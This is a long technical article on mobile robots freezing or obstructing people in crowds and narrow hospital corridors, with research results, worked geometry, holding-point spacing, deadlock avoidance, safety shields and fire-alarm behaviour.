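The researchers report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative one. However, a larger share of the cooperative planners' runs took place in thin crowds, which are easier. The last column uses the published counts for each density to estimate how the cooperative planners would have done in the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative one. By this estimate, the noncooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the better cooperative one. Trautman also decided when to stop the robot and knew which planner was in use, so some bias is possible. Even so, a difference this large probably reflects a real benefit from modelling cooperation.

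The noncooperative planner seldom literally froze. It tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. The reactive planner stopped moving forward in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre and waited for them to thin out, so the researchers have no runs for it above that average density.

This planner got a perfect score on the safety measure, although its robot was standing in the middle of a lunchtime crowd. The researchers timed the robot's journeys but not how long patrons were delayed, so the experiment does not show how much the waiting robot obstructed them.

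The 0.55 figure is also a poor guide for other buildings. Trautman scaled the densities so that 1 means a crowd standing shoulder to shoulder, and a caption in the thesis mentions 20 people in 10 m², which, taken literally, is two per square metre.

### A mismatch of pace

Complete freezing may be the extreme form of a more common problem. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, cite earlier experiments in which performance was three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, while freezing began only at 0.55. They don't specify which aspect of performance they mean. A density of 0.2 people per square metre is about ten people in a 20 m stretch of the hospital corridor, which is busy but not unusual.

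Sun and colleagues argue that the robot misjudges how willing people are to make room. As an illustration, they simulate a robot and a pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. Each has a preferred path and some flexibility, meaning willingness to depart from that path. The result depends on how the planner treats the pedestrian's flexibility:

- If it predicts the pedestrian's path first and then plans around it, it expects the pedestrian to leave no room, and the robot dodges unnecessarily.
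- If it predicts and plans together but assumes that people are as flexible at the door as in an open room, it expects the pedestrian to slow down and then dart through. The robot's own plan is similarly aggressive.
- If it lets the flexibility of both change as they approach the door, it predicts that they will make room for each other, and they pass through together.

The researchers call this an "anecdotal case study", and one simulated encounter is not enough to estimate how often such misjudgements occur. But the explanation fits the airport cleaning robot that stopped in front of a couple and a mother with her child, where there was no dense crowd that could have caused it to stop.

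An overly cautious robot can also get in people's way without freezing. A cart that creeps through a doorway blocks it for much longer than one that drives through at normal speed, and this will not appear in a log of complete stops.

### How current learned planners fare

Many recent planners learn by trial and error in simulated crowds. The best of them seldom freeze, but they still collide with people.

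In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) tested planners in a simulated arena 3 m square with 11 to 21 pedestrians, or 1.2 to 2.3 people per square metre. With their own learned planner, the robot was stationary or nearly stationary less than 1% of the time. It reached its goal without a collision in 96% of runs in the thinnest crowd and 86% in the densest. Including runs with collisions, it reached the goal in about 99% of runs in the densest crowd, so in roughly one run in eight it reached the goal after hitting somebody. With two older learned planners, SARL and DS-RNN, the robot reached the goal without a collision in fewer than half of runs, even in the thinnest crowd.

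The researchers also tested ORCA, a geometric method that assumes everyone will share in avoiding collisions. Even with everybody's exact position and velocity, it froze more as the crowd grew, and its collision-free success rate fell from 95% to 75%.

How much a planner freezes or collides also depends on whether people react to the robot. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real pedestrians to create two versions of its simulation. In one, simulated pedestrians had the same starting points and destinations as the real ones but avoided the robot. In the other, they repeated the recorded movements and ignored the robot. A run timed out if the robot took more than three times as long as a direct journey would take.

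| Planner | Timeouts, people react | Collisions, people react | Timeouts, people do not react | Collisions, people do not react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 23% | 0% | 13% | 26% |
| SARL (learned) | 22% | 0% | 5% | 71% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 44% |
| Short-range optimizer | 2% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| HiCrowd (learned, with the same optimizer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Every planner collided more often when people did not react. SARL timed out less often, but it did not necessarily freeze less, because a collision ended the run before it could time out.

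With HiCrowd, a robot looks for a group of people going its way and follows them. Zhu and colleagues ran it 20 times in a busy science museum and saw no freezing or collisions. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the test area was wide with few fixed obstacles. A supervisor also had to hold the robot's handle throughout, which may have made visitors more willing to give way.

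Adding a stopping rule to a learned planner can bring freezing back. *TASC* (2026) tested a learned planner in simulation. The planner rarely timed out, but its collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% of runs with five pedestrians to 17.4% with ten. In most of these collisions, a pedestrian walked into a robot they had seen. The researchers then added a rule that stopped the robot's forward motion whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, 14.0% of runs now timed out, and the collision rate rose to 30.9% because people walked into the stopped robot. Real people would probably avoid the robot more often than the simulated pedestrians, which yielded only weakly. Still, the test shows that stopping earlier can increase collisions.

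Other simulations may make learned planners look better than they would be in a building. In the crowd-size test in *SNAP* (2026), pedestrians walked at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, which is slow for most adults. Success fell from 82.0% with 10 pedestrians to 73.2% with 16, and in a separate test, faster walkers caused much more difficulty than larger crowds. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) points out that a widely used simulator let robots leave the test area and drive round the crowd, which a robot in a corridor cannot do.

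### Rules that leave no allowed position

A non-obstruction rule can freeze a robot even when its predictions are correct. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to go through a corridor 1.5 m wide and 20 m long. It must stay at least 0.5 m from people and also leave them room to pass at that distance. If the robot keeps against one wall and a person 0.5 m wide keeps against the other, the distance between them is

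1.5 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4 m

The space is 10 cm too narrow for the person to pass the robot at the required distance. If the robot stops half a metre in front of the person, it keeps its distance but blocks the way. If it lets the person squeeze past, it breaks the distance rule. A planner that allows for cooperation does not find a solution either, because the person is already against the wall and cannot make any more room.

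Even if the robot waits until the corridor is empty before going in, it can still meet someone inside. At 0.8 m/s it needs 25 seconds to get through, and in that time a person walking at 1.3 m/s covers 32.5 m. Someone 32 m beyond the far end when the robot sets off, perhaps around a corner or behind a door, can therefore reach the corridor before the robot leaves it. Backing out from the halfway point would take 12.5 seconds, and somebody else may have come in behind the robot, so a robot that must guarantee compliance will never enter.

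This refusal can be out of proportion to the risk. If one person arrives at the far end every ten minutes on average, the chance of an arrival during the 25 seconds is about 4%. The robot would give up about 24 harmless trips to prevent one meeting. That meeting might cause a person on foot a few seconds of discomfort, but the robot would completely block the way for a patient on a metre-wide bed, even if it were flush against the wall.

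Whether the robot may enter the corridor also depends on how the operator writes the rule. A person needs 1.0 m, including the required distance, but the robot leaves at most 0.9 m. If the rule says the corridor must always be wide enough, the robot breaks it on entering, even when the building is empty. If the rule instead allows a place to be too narrow for up to 10 seconds, the operator has to define "place". If each point counts separately, the robot complies, because it is 0.8 m long and passes any point in one second. If the whole corridor counts as one place, the robot breaks the rule, because the trip takes 25 seconds.

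Small changes in the measurements can matter just as much. The robot and the person would have exactly enough room if the robot were 0.5 m wide, the corridor 1.6 m wide or the required distance 0.4 m. An engineer can check this before the robot goes into service by comparing the width of each route at its narrowest point with the combined width of the robot, the person and the required distance.

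### Three kinds of freezing in the logs

A robot that freezes may refuse to enter a passage, stop inside it or dither. The robot's position and movement distinguish between these failures, but a low completion rate does not.

| Failure | Position | Speed | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to enter | Outside the passage | Zero | The planner keeps rejecting the same route, and other robots may queue behind |
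| Stopping inside | In the passage | Zero | The planner reports no acceptable move, and there is a long unbroken spell below the required width |
| Dithering | Inside or outside | Often above zero | The robot drives or turns a lot but makes little progress, and its commands keep changing direction |

A frozen robot, a robot waiting for an elevator and a robot with a failed motor all have a speed of zero, so the log has to record why the robot stopped, as well as where and for how long.

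Dithering is the easiest of these failures to miss. Zhu and colleagues measured freezing as the share of time the robot's speed was zero. When people reacted to the robot, ORCA timed out in 23% of runs, but by this measure it was frozen only 1.3% of the time. It was nearly always moving, but often not towards its goal, and its average path was 40 m long, compared with 19 m for HiCrowd.

A better check compares the distance driven with the progress made. For example, a robot that rolls 0.3 m forward and 0.3 m back every six seconds drives 6 m a minute but makes no progress.

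Turning on the spot also needs its own entry in the log. When the better cooperative planner in the cafeteria could not move the robot forward, it kept turning the robot to look for an opening. One patron noticed and stepped sideways with the robot to stay in front of it, which the researchers called the "robot dance". They considered the turning useful because people cannot tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them. Turning would be less useful with a hospital cart, because a cart 1.5 m long and 0.91 m wide sweeps out a circle about 1.75 m across, leaving at most 0.69 m clear in a corridor 2.44 m wide.

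### When a frozen robot is the obstruction

A robot that stays out of a corridor is usually harmless if it waits at a holding point. Its delivery will be late, which may matter if it is carrying a blood sample, but people can still get past. If there is no holding point, the robot may wait in the doorway or on a curb ramp, as the robots in Pittsburgh did, and block the entrance instead of the corridor.

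When a robot stops inside the 1.5 m corridor, its position determines who can get past. If it is flush against the wall, it leaves 0.9 m, which is enough for someone on foot but 1 cm less than the minimum for a wheelchair route and too narrow for a bed. A robot that tries to stay equally far from both walls will freeze in the middle, leaving 0.45 m on each side. That is narrower than the person in the example, so nobody can get past.

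People's reactions can also keep the robot frozen. In the cafeteria, the reactive planner could wait for the crowd to move on. In a narrow corridor, waiting leads to a deadlock, because the robot and the people waiting in front of it block each other. As more people arrive, the planner has even fewer paths, and it may find none until somebody turns back or moves the robot.

Denser crowds make freezing harder to avoid. *Frozone* (2020), a method for steering robots away from places where they might freeze, does not claim to prevent freezing completely in dense crowds unless people cooperate. This is a particular problem for escape routes, which may be nearly empty for months and then fill with people within a minute or two. If a robot has never frozen in ordinary traffic, that is little evidence that it will keep moving during an evacuation.

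## Planning and enforcing the rule without freezing

Most remedies for freezing work by giving the robot an acceptable move. A designer can start by adding places in the building where the robot can wait, so that it can get out of people's way even if it predicts their movements badly. Better planning helps with the remaining encounters. If a learned policy drives the robot, a separate check also has to enforce the rule. Staff have to deal with any robot that cannot move at all.

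### Holding points and their spacing

A holding point can be a side room, a recess or a stretch of corridor wide enough for people to pass a waiting robot. The distance between holding points depends on how quickly a robot has to clear the way. Suppose it has 10 seconds from the moment it cannot go on or somebody needs to get past. At 0.8 m/s it covers 8 m in that time, so it must always be within 8 m of a holding point. If it can reverse, the points can be up to 16 m apart, because the nearer one is never more than 8 m away, but if it can only drive forwards, they can be at most 8 m apart, because it may have just passed one.

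The 16 m spacing works only if the robot can reach the nearer point. When it meets someone head-on in a narrow corridor, that person stands between the robot and the point ahead, so the robot has to go back to the previous point, which may be almost 16 m away. The points in such corridors therefore have to be 8 m apart, even for a robot that can reverse.

Reacting and braking shorten this distance further. Suppose the robot needs one second to recognize the problem, and speeds up and brakes at 1 m/s². It rolls on for 1.12 m before it stops, and then has to cover that distance again in reverse. If it was *x* metres past the last holding point when the person appeared, the time it needs to get back is

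4 + *x*/0.8 seconds

The table applies this to the 20 m corridor from the earlier example, with a holding point at each end.

| Time allowed | Farthest the robot may be past a holding point | Extra holding points needed along the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 4.8 m | 4 |
| 20 s | 12.8 m | 1 |
| 30 s | 20.8 m | None |

A longer limit requires less building work but makes people wait longer. Four recesses in 20 m would rarely be worth building, so a hospital might prefer to widen the corridor or send the robot another way.

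A recess for a robot 0.6 m wide must be at least 0.6 m deep, and longer than the robot if it has to steer in. California's notice on hospital carts bans parking in alcoves off exit corridors, so a hospital there would need side rooms, or the regulator would have to agree that a robot giving way for a few seconds is not parked. Staff may also leave trolleys in a recess, so the robot should check that the next holding point is free before it leaves its current one.

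### One-way corridors and quiet hours

One-way routes keep robots from meeting each other head-on. Two robots 0.6 m wide, side by side in a 1.5 m corridor, leave only 0.3 m of free width. But people still walk both ways, so a one-way rule doesn't help someone coming towards a robot. It can also lengthen trips, which keeps robots in people's way for longer.

Scheduling trips for quiet hours reduces how often robots meet people. If one person an hour arrives at the far end of the 20 m corridor at night, instead of one every ten minutes, the chance of an arrival during the robot's trip falls from about 4% to 0.7%. Night scheduling works better for linen than for urgent blood samples. It also does little to keep escape routes clear, since people may have to leave the building at three in the morning, when fewer staff are around to move a stalled cart.

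### Well-formed layouts

*Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures* (Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner, 2015) gives a formal condition for the places where robots in a warehouse fleet may stop, called endpoints. A layout is valid if a path connects any two endpoints while staying at least *r* from the walls and 2*r* from every other endpoint, where *r* is the radius of the largest robot. A robot standing at an endpoint then never cuts off another robot's route. *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014) gives the same condition.

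Warehouse researchers usually call such layouts "well-formed". *Online Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Task Deadlines* (2024) gives three conditions: the number of tasks must be finite, there must be at least as many parking places (not counting pickup and delivery points) as robots, and a path must connect any two of these places or points without crossing a third. *Standby-Based Deadlock Avoidance Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (2022) explains that a robot can then go to a parking place at any time and stay as long as necessary. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding for Online Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (2017) proves that robots can complete every task in such a layout.

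The proof by Čáp and colleagues shows why the condition works. Each robot plans around the trajectories that the others have already announced, all of which end at endpoints. In the worst case, it waits at its own endpoint until every other robot has arrived, then drives round them. It can wait there safely because the others have planned around it, and the layout guarantees a path past them. Its new trajectory also ends at an endpoint, so the same argument applies to the next robot.

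*MultiPush* (2026) describes a case where the condition fails. Its robots push objects to fixed places, and a robot that rests where a push ended may block a later task. If an idle robot is in the way, the planner first moves it to a nearby safe parking place, which would be useful in hospital fleets too. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) reports finding no earlier work on designing well-formed layouts that waste little space, so an architect can check a plan against the condition but has no established method for drawing a compact plan that meets it.

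The condition needs changes when robots must leave room for people instead of other robots, and the first is to require more width. A robot in the 1.5 m corridor leaves 0.9 m beside it. That is plenty for another such robot, so the layout may be valid for the fleet, but a hospital bed cannot pass. The required distance from an endpoint should therefore be the robot's radius plus half the width of the widest thing that has to get through.

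People also do not announce their trajectories, and they stop in places other than endpoints. In a busy hospital, there may never be a moment when everyone else has arrived. Half of the guarantee still holds, because a robot at a suitable endpoint leaves people room. But the robot is not guaranteed to reach its destination or to find the way to the next endpoint open. The proof also assumes that every robot follows its trajectory exactly, so it does not cover one that stalls in an aisle.

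### Planning around people

Cooperative planning made the robot safer in the cafeteria experiments, but it works only where people have room to move aside. It does not help in a corridor too narrow for that.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to choose a robot's path. Software generates collision-free paths, keeps three to six clearly different ones and draws them on the robot's camera image. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then picks the path that least interrupts what people are doing. In tests in four kinds of social situation, a legged robot using this system spent less time in people's personal space than robots using the alternatives.

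That is a measure of comfort, and the system has two gaps in handling obstruction. It predicts people's movements only 2.4 seconds ahead. A person walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 3 m in that time, so the system could not predict a meeting halfway along a 20 m corridor. Every candidate path also ends at the robot's goal, so the robot cannot choose to wait at a holding point unless a designer adds that option.

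*Frozone* steers the robot away from places where it could get stuck or be in people's way. The software uses a depth camera to find pedestrians moving closer to the robot, predicts where each will be a moment later, and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. If the robot is heading into this zone, it turns just far enough to avoid the zone or passes behind the nearest pedestrian. The method does not rely on people to cooperate. In crowds denser than one person per square metre, a learned collision-avoidance policy takes over.

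The researchers compared it in simulation with three other methods. They counted a robot as frozen if it was stuck or oscillating for more than 10 seconds.

| Simulated scene | Measure | *Frozone* | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, head-on from 3 m | Froze | 0% | 100% each |
| One pedestrian, head-on from 4 m | Froze | 0% | 81–100% |
| One pedestrian crossing, 3 m away | Froze | 0% | 5–23% |
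| Corridor with 15 pedestrians | Reached goal without collision | 60% | 10–40% |
| Crossing a stream of pedestrians | Reached goal without collision | 80% | 40–60% |
| Five pedestrians close together | Reached goal without collision | 60% | 60–70% |
| Ten pedestrians | Reached goal without collision | 80% | 20–80% |

The head-on results are impressive because in those tests the pedestrian walked up to the robot and stopped in front of it, which is how many real blockages begin. But the freezing rates come only from scenes with one pedestrian. In the corridor, the robot still failed in four runs out of ten. The researchers write that their method had the best success rate in every scene, but another method did better with five pedestrians.

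The robot also needs free space to turn into. In a 1.5 m corridor with a person straight ahead, every direction leads to the person or a wall. The researchers mention that a frozen robot could retrace its path to find free space, but this usually requires a map of the surroundings. A building with mapped holding points already has much of what the robot needs to do this.

### Preventing deadlock at a doorway

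Two robots that reach a narrow doorway together may both brake and then wait for each other. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, try to prevent this by changing the robots' speeds before they arrive. A "social mini-game" is an encounter in which all of two agents' preferred trajectories conflict for some time, as at a door wide enough for only one. The researchers count a robot as deadlocked if it hasn't reached its goal and its command stays at zero for longer than a threshold, typically a few seconds.

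Such deadlocks come from symmetry. If two robots have the same speed and the same distance to go, neither has a reason to be first. Suppose each robot has length *l* and is at distance *d* from the doorway. For one to clear the opening before the other arrives, it must travel *d* + *l* while the other travels *d*. The ratio of their speeds must therefore be at least

1 + *l*/*d*

The ratio is 2 at one robot length from the door, and the researchers use this value for two robots. A robot 0.8 m long that adjusted its speed 4 m from the door would need a ratio of only 1.2, so adjusting early allows a much smaller change.

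The software detects a likely deadlock when the angle between the line joining the robots and their relative velocity falls below about 0.3 radians (roughly 18°). One robot then speeds up and the other slows down, while a control barrier function keeps them from colliding. The function's value is positive as long as the robots are a safe distance apart, and each command may reduce it by no more than a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, a value of 1 can fall to 0.9 and then to 0.81, but it never reaches zero.

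In simulation, two robots approached a gap about 0.5 m wide. Three planners without a way to handle deadlock got stuck every time, while the new method produced no deadlocks or collisions. Several older methods also got both robots through, but less smoothly. Robots using one that nudges them at random strayed 1.87 m from their preferred paths, compared with 0.09 m for the new method. When the researchers applied only the speed ratios to learned policies in another simulator, 76% of runs at a doorway succeeded, so the ratios cannot make up for an unreliable policy.

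Pedestrians can't be made to follow the speed rule, so the robot makes the whole adjustment. If it is slower than the person, it slows to half the person's speed or less. If it is faster, it speeds up to at least twice the person's speed, as far as its own limit allows. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s would slow to 0.65 m/s to let someone walking at 1.3 m/s go first, but speed up to 1 m/s to get ahead of someone with a walking frame moving at 0.5 m/s. The rule therefore makes the robot cut in front of slow walkers, who often need the most room.

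The trials with people were demonstrations and did not measure success rates. At a doorway, the robot slowed down and followed a person through. At an intersection, it went first when the person hesitated. For a non-obstruction rule, it would be better if a robot outside a doorway always slowed down, and sped up only when it was already in the opening and on its way out.

In their survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) recommend preventing deadlocks instead of resolving them afterwards. They also favour minimally invasive methods, in which a robot changes its speed but not its heading. Moving aside to wait is invasive by this standard. But it is often the best thing a robot can do for someone who needs to get past, such as a porter with a bed, because a robot that only slows down is still in the way.

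Robots can be good at resolving deadlocks with each other. In one method that the survey covers, robots whose average speed has dropped too low share their positions and calculate a joint plan, which raised the success rate from 15% to 99% in some tests. A pedestrian cannot take part in that exchange. The survey leaves open whether methods for forecasting people's paths, which do well in sparse crowds, still work when people weave past and yield to each other in tight spaces.

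### Asking people to move

A robot can also ask people to make room, using a voice, a light or a small movement. People often make room without being asked, as many pedestrians did on the Arizona campus, and *Frozone* reports that real-world tests were easier than simulation because people generally cooperated. These observations do not show how well asking works, and they come mostly from people who were able to step aside.

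Making way for the robot is much harder for some people than for others. Someone on foot loses a second, but a wheelchair user halfway along the narrow corridor may have to reverse for 10 m, and a patient on a bed depends on whoever is pushing it. A deaf person may miss a spoken request, or a blind person a light. A nurse who works on the robot's route may have to make way for it twenty times a shift.

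A robot can also make a person give way by stopping, without any signal. In Chandra and colleagues' intersection demonstration, a robot with standard planning software stopped in front of a person and moved on only after the person stepped back.

The robot should ask people to move only when it cannot reach a holding point by itself. Announcing its own move, such as backing into the room on the left, is more useful because people then know where to stand. Time spent blocking the way should still count after a request, or a robot could comply with the rule by repeating "excuse me" in a doorway. The log should record each request, since a robot that often needs people to move probably has the wrong route.

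### Ranking rules that conflict

In the 1.5 m corridor, a planner that treats both the 0.5 m distance and the duty to let people past as absolute can find no permitted move. Designers of automated cars face the same problem, for instance when a car has to leave its lane to avoid a crash, and some rank the rules by priority.

*Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a pass-or-fail test based on a ranking of the rules. A trajectory fails if the car could have taken another that broke only lower-ranked rules. A robot's planner can use the same idea. It first looks for a path that obeys every rule, and if there is none, it drops the lowest-ranked rule and searches again.

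A sensible order of priorities for a robot in an escape route is first to avoid hitting anyone, then to keep the route open, then to keep a comfortable distance from people, and last to deliver on time. The table applies this order to a robot that meets a pedestrian in the 1.5 m corridor and has 10 seconds to clear the way.

| Robot's move | Highest-ranked rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| Drive on down the middle | Avoid striking anyone |
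| Stop in the middle | Keep the route open |
| Reverse from 10 m past the holding point, taking 16.5 s | Keep the route open |
| Keep to the wall and let the person pass 0.4 m away | Keep a comfortable distance |
| Reverse from 4 m past the holding point, taking 9 s | Deliver on time |

The robot should reverse if it is still close to the holding point, and otherwise keep to the wall. If the person is pushing a bed, keeping to the wall does not help, so the robot has to reverse even though it will miss the limit.

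Keeping the escape route clear should rank above people's comfort. Someone who dislikes squeezing past a robot can wait or walk on, but people behind a blocked exit have no such choice and may die in a fire. Avoiding hitting people should rank higher still. A loaded cart that pushes through people to clear an exit will almost certainly injure someone to prevent an injury that might not happen, and anyone it knocks down may then block the exit.

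A strict ranking can also freeze the robot. Any movement among people carries some collision risk, so a robot that had to minimize this risk before considering anything else would never move. The top rule therefore needs a standard the robot can meet, such as always being able to stop before contact if people move no faster than an assumed top speed. Once the robot meets that standard, a further small reduction in risk should not outweigh clearing an exit.

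People can reasonably disagree about the lower ranks. Mehdipour and colleagues mention a study that collected people's judgments of 92 traffic scenarios and used them to compare a ranking with models learned from data. A hospital could similarly ask nurses, porters and wheelchair users to judge scenes from its own corridors.

### Shields for learned policies

Training can make a learned policy likely to follow these rules, but it usually provides no guarantee. A shield adds one by checking each command before the robot carries it out. Mehdipour and colleagues describe the equivalent for cars, an emergency controller that takes over only if the normal controller does something unsafe. Researchers have used such safeguards on learned policies for changing lanes. A shield for a robot works in a repeating cycle:

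1. The policy proposes a command for the next fraction of a second.
2. The shield calculates where the robot could be after that command, and where people could be by then.
3. It checks whether a safe fallback action would still exist in every one of those cases.
4. If so, the robot carries out the command. If not, it carries out the fallback action that the shield found in the previous cycle.

The robot starts with a fallback available, and the shield accepts only commands that preserve one, so there is always something safe to do.

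Stopping is the usual fallback, but a robot that stops in a doorway breaks the non-obstruction rule. Suppose a cart 1.5 m long drives at 0.8 m/s towards a doorway, and a trolley stands 1 m beyond the opening. The cart needs 0.32 m to stop, so the shield accepts every command until the cart is almost at the trolley. The shield then stops the cart, as its designer intended, but about half a metre of the cart is still in the doorway and nobody can get through.

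The fallback should instead be to reach a holding point within the time limit. The shield should accept only commands that keep this possible and also leave the cart able to brake. Before the cart enters the doorway, the shield must therefore confirm that the cart has either a clear way to a holding point beyond it or enough time to back out to the last one.

This makes the shield depend on the layout. In the 20 m corridor with a 10-second limit and holding points only at the ends, the shield would turn the robot back after 4.8 m, so the robot would never get through. With four more holding points, 4 m apart, the robot could travel the whole corridor. The shield also has to reserve a separate holding point for each robot, since two robots with the same fallback could block each other. Čáp and colleagues similarly assume that no two robots ever have the same destination.

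The guarantee holds only if the robot detects people and obstacles in time and its map shows the holding points correctly. The robot must treat any floor it cannot see as occupied. The calculation must use the braking distance of a fully loaded cart on the slipperiest floor it will cross.

Assumptions about people are harder to justify. If the shield allows for anything a person might do, it would reject every command that takes the robot into a narrow passage, because someone could always step behind the robot and cut off its retreat. If the shield assumes that people keep walking as they are, the guarantee fails as soon as one of them stops. Mehdipour and colleagues make a similar criticism of proofs that assume the car in front keeps a constant speed.

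An operator can realistically make only a conditional guarantee, for example that the robot will reach a holding point within 10 seconds if nobody closes the way behind it. The operator should write this condition down and use the logs to count how often it fails. When it fails, the robot must still stop rather than hit someone, but the log should record an obstruction and the robot should call for help.

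A designer can build the rule into the plan instead of checking a policy's commands one by one. In *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control*, Juvvi, Kurne and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by trial and error to perform a small set of simple movements and recorded how far each took it in a given time. A planner then joined these movements into the route with the highest robustness for a rule written in STL. When the rule changes, the planner makes a new route, and the robot needs no retraining.

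The method was demonstrated on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. It could handle places that were closed during known periods, so it would suit a corridor that robots must avoid during visiting hours, but people do not come and go at known times. The method also estimates travel times by fitting a curve to past runs, so a heavily loaded robot could take longer than planned.

### When the robot cannot move

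No planner or shield can move a robot with a dead motor, so the operator has to plan for people to reopen the way, and can work out in advance whether they will be quick enough. Under the earlier rule, a robot must call for help within 15 seconds and the way must be open within two minutes. If someone needs 15 seconds to notice the call and set off, and 30 seconds to release the cart and push it aside, 60 seconds remain for getting there. At 1.3 m/s that is 78 m, which may cover a ward but not another floor. Unless someone is within that distance on every shift, the operator can't count on meeting the two-minute limit.

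The cart also needs a manual release that frees its brakes and wheels without power. The Veterans Affairs manual sets a limit of 25 pounds of force for a 650-pound cart. At the same ratio, a 1,000-pound (450 kg) cart would take about 38 pounds (170 newtons), which is a hard push for one person. On a ramp with a slope of one in twelve, the same cart would pull downhill with about 370 newtons once its brakes were released. The release should therefore work only while someone holds it, and staff should practise with a loaded cart.

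Remote operators can help when a robot can't work out its next move but can still drive. Suppose one operator looks after 30 robots, each of which needs two minutes of help every four hours. The operator is then busy for 15 minutes of every hour, so about one call in four has to wait. If a map error stops ten robots at once, the last waits 18 minutes for help. A network failure is worse, because it can stop the robots and cut off the operator at the same time.

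Protective stops that someone has to acknowledge by hand need the same planning, and the operator should count them when deciding how many staff to train. Those staff also need to know where to push the cart, so the floor plan or a mark on the floor should show the nearest holding point.

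## What the robot should do when an alarm sounds

When a fire alarm sounds, people start to fill the corridors and every robot in the building has to change what it is doing. A robot can stop where it is, pull over to the wall, go to a holding room, leave the building or try to help people get out. The more a robot tries to do, the more equipment has to keep working during the fire.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
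|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | An alarm signal and brakes | The robot may be in a doorway or the middle of a corridor |
| Pull over to the wall | Also a free stretch of wall | The robot narrows the route and may block a side door |
| Go to a holding room | Also a map, a powered door and space in the room | The robot drives among evacuees and may find the door shut |
| Leave the building | Also a route without stairs or elevators | The robot takes up room in an exit that people need |
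| Help people out | Also software that can interpret people's movements | The robot may get in the way or lead people to the wrong place |

### What hospitals and suppliers do

UNC Hospitals in North Carolina began expanding its fleet of TUGs, Aethon's delivery robots, from 2 to 18 in January 2018. *The TUG robots are coming* (2018), a notice to its staff, asks them to keep the robots' designated emergency stopping places free. When the fire alarm sounds, staff are to treat the robots as ordinary carts and make sure that none is in an exit passageway or blocking a corridor or doorway. To move a robot, they press its red button and push it to the side, but never into a stairwell or closet. The hospital therefore doesn't rely on the robots to reach their stopping places unaided.

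Stanford Hospital in California had 23 TUG robots in 2020. They pull over to the side of the hallway as soon as a fire alarm sounds, according to HFM Magazine's *Robots assist Stanford Hospital's environmental services team* (2020). They also stop the moment anyone touches them. If someone in a crowded corridor brushes against a robot that is halfway through pulling over, it could stop at an angle and may take up more width than before. A hospital can test for this by touching a robot while it pulls over.

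A robot that pulls over wherever it is can also block something people need. MiR's *In case of fire*, guidance for the company's mobile robots, recommends a local contingency plan that keeps them from stopping or failing in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers and first-aid equipment. Since a robot can break down anywhere along its route, following this advice fully would mean keeping the robots' normal routes away from exits.

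Suppliers also sell links between fire alarms and robot fleets. Eastern Lift Truck, a US dealer, points out in *Security and Fire Systems* that forklift drivers must park clear of exits and extinguishers during a fire. It offers software that gives every robotic truck a top-priority mission to do the same. The source is marketing material and doesn't show how well the software works.

MiR's *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* lists another company's add-on, which sends MiR robots out of predefined zones when it receives an alarm signal. MiR takes no responsibility for the add-on, which needs its own power supply and an Ethernet or Wi-Fi connection. Its single digital input can register that there is an alarm but not where the fire is. A hospital with several smoke compartments would also need the fire's location, or a robot might drive towards it.

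The link between the alarm system and the robots can fail in a fire. If the robots change their behaviour only when they receive an alarm message, a power cut that disables the Wi-Fi could leave them making deliveries during an evacuation. It is safer for the alarm system to send a regular "no alarm" message and for the robots to treat its absence as an alarm. A brief network fault would then interrupt deliveries for a few minutes.

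California's notice on hospital carts asks for holding rooms, but the fire may be in the holding room. HCAI requires smoke detectors throughout any room where carts park and recharge. The door's opener must run on the hospital's essential electrical system, which has backup power. A hospital should also show that a cart will not open the door if a detector inside has gone off. A cart kept out for this reason needs a second place to go.

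### How evacuees rate robots that make way

In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) used a computer game to compare four ways robots could respond to a fire alarm. Each of 56 participants escaped alone from a virtual hotel along a corridor 2.2 m wide and 30 m long, where they met four small robots. For half of the participants, the corridor had recesses deep enough to hold a robot. Everyone experienced all four responses and then ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

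| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Hid in a recess, or stood against the wall if there was none | 1.29 |
| Left along the wall | 2.25 |
| Froze | 2.91 |
| Left by the shortest path, down the middle | 3.55 |

When the robots hid, participants' closest distance to a robot was 1.66 m with recesses and 0.81 m without. When the robots left along the wall, participants felt more delayed with recesses than without, although their recorded movements were no different. The researchers suggest that people who can see a recess expect a robot to use it.

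Driving down the middle may have ranked last for another reason. The virtual robots halved their speed when a person came within 5 m and stopped when the person came within 1.5 m, so a robot on the shortest path could end up standing in the middle of the corridor, which is worse than stopping near the edge.

Zhou and colleagues caution that the ranking may change in a crowd, where robots standing against a wall can contribute to a jam and robots moving with the flow may do better. All participants were aged 18 to 34, and the robots measured only 0.55 by 0.4 m. A 0.91 m cart against the wall of the same corridor would leave 1.29 m of clear width.

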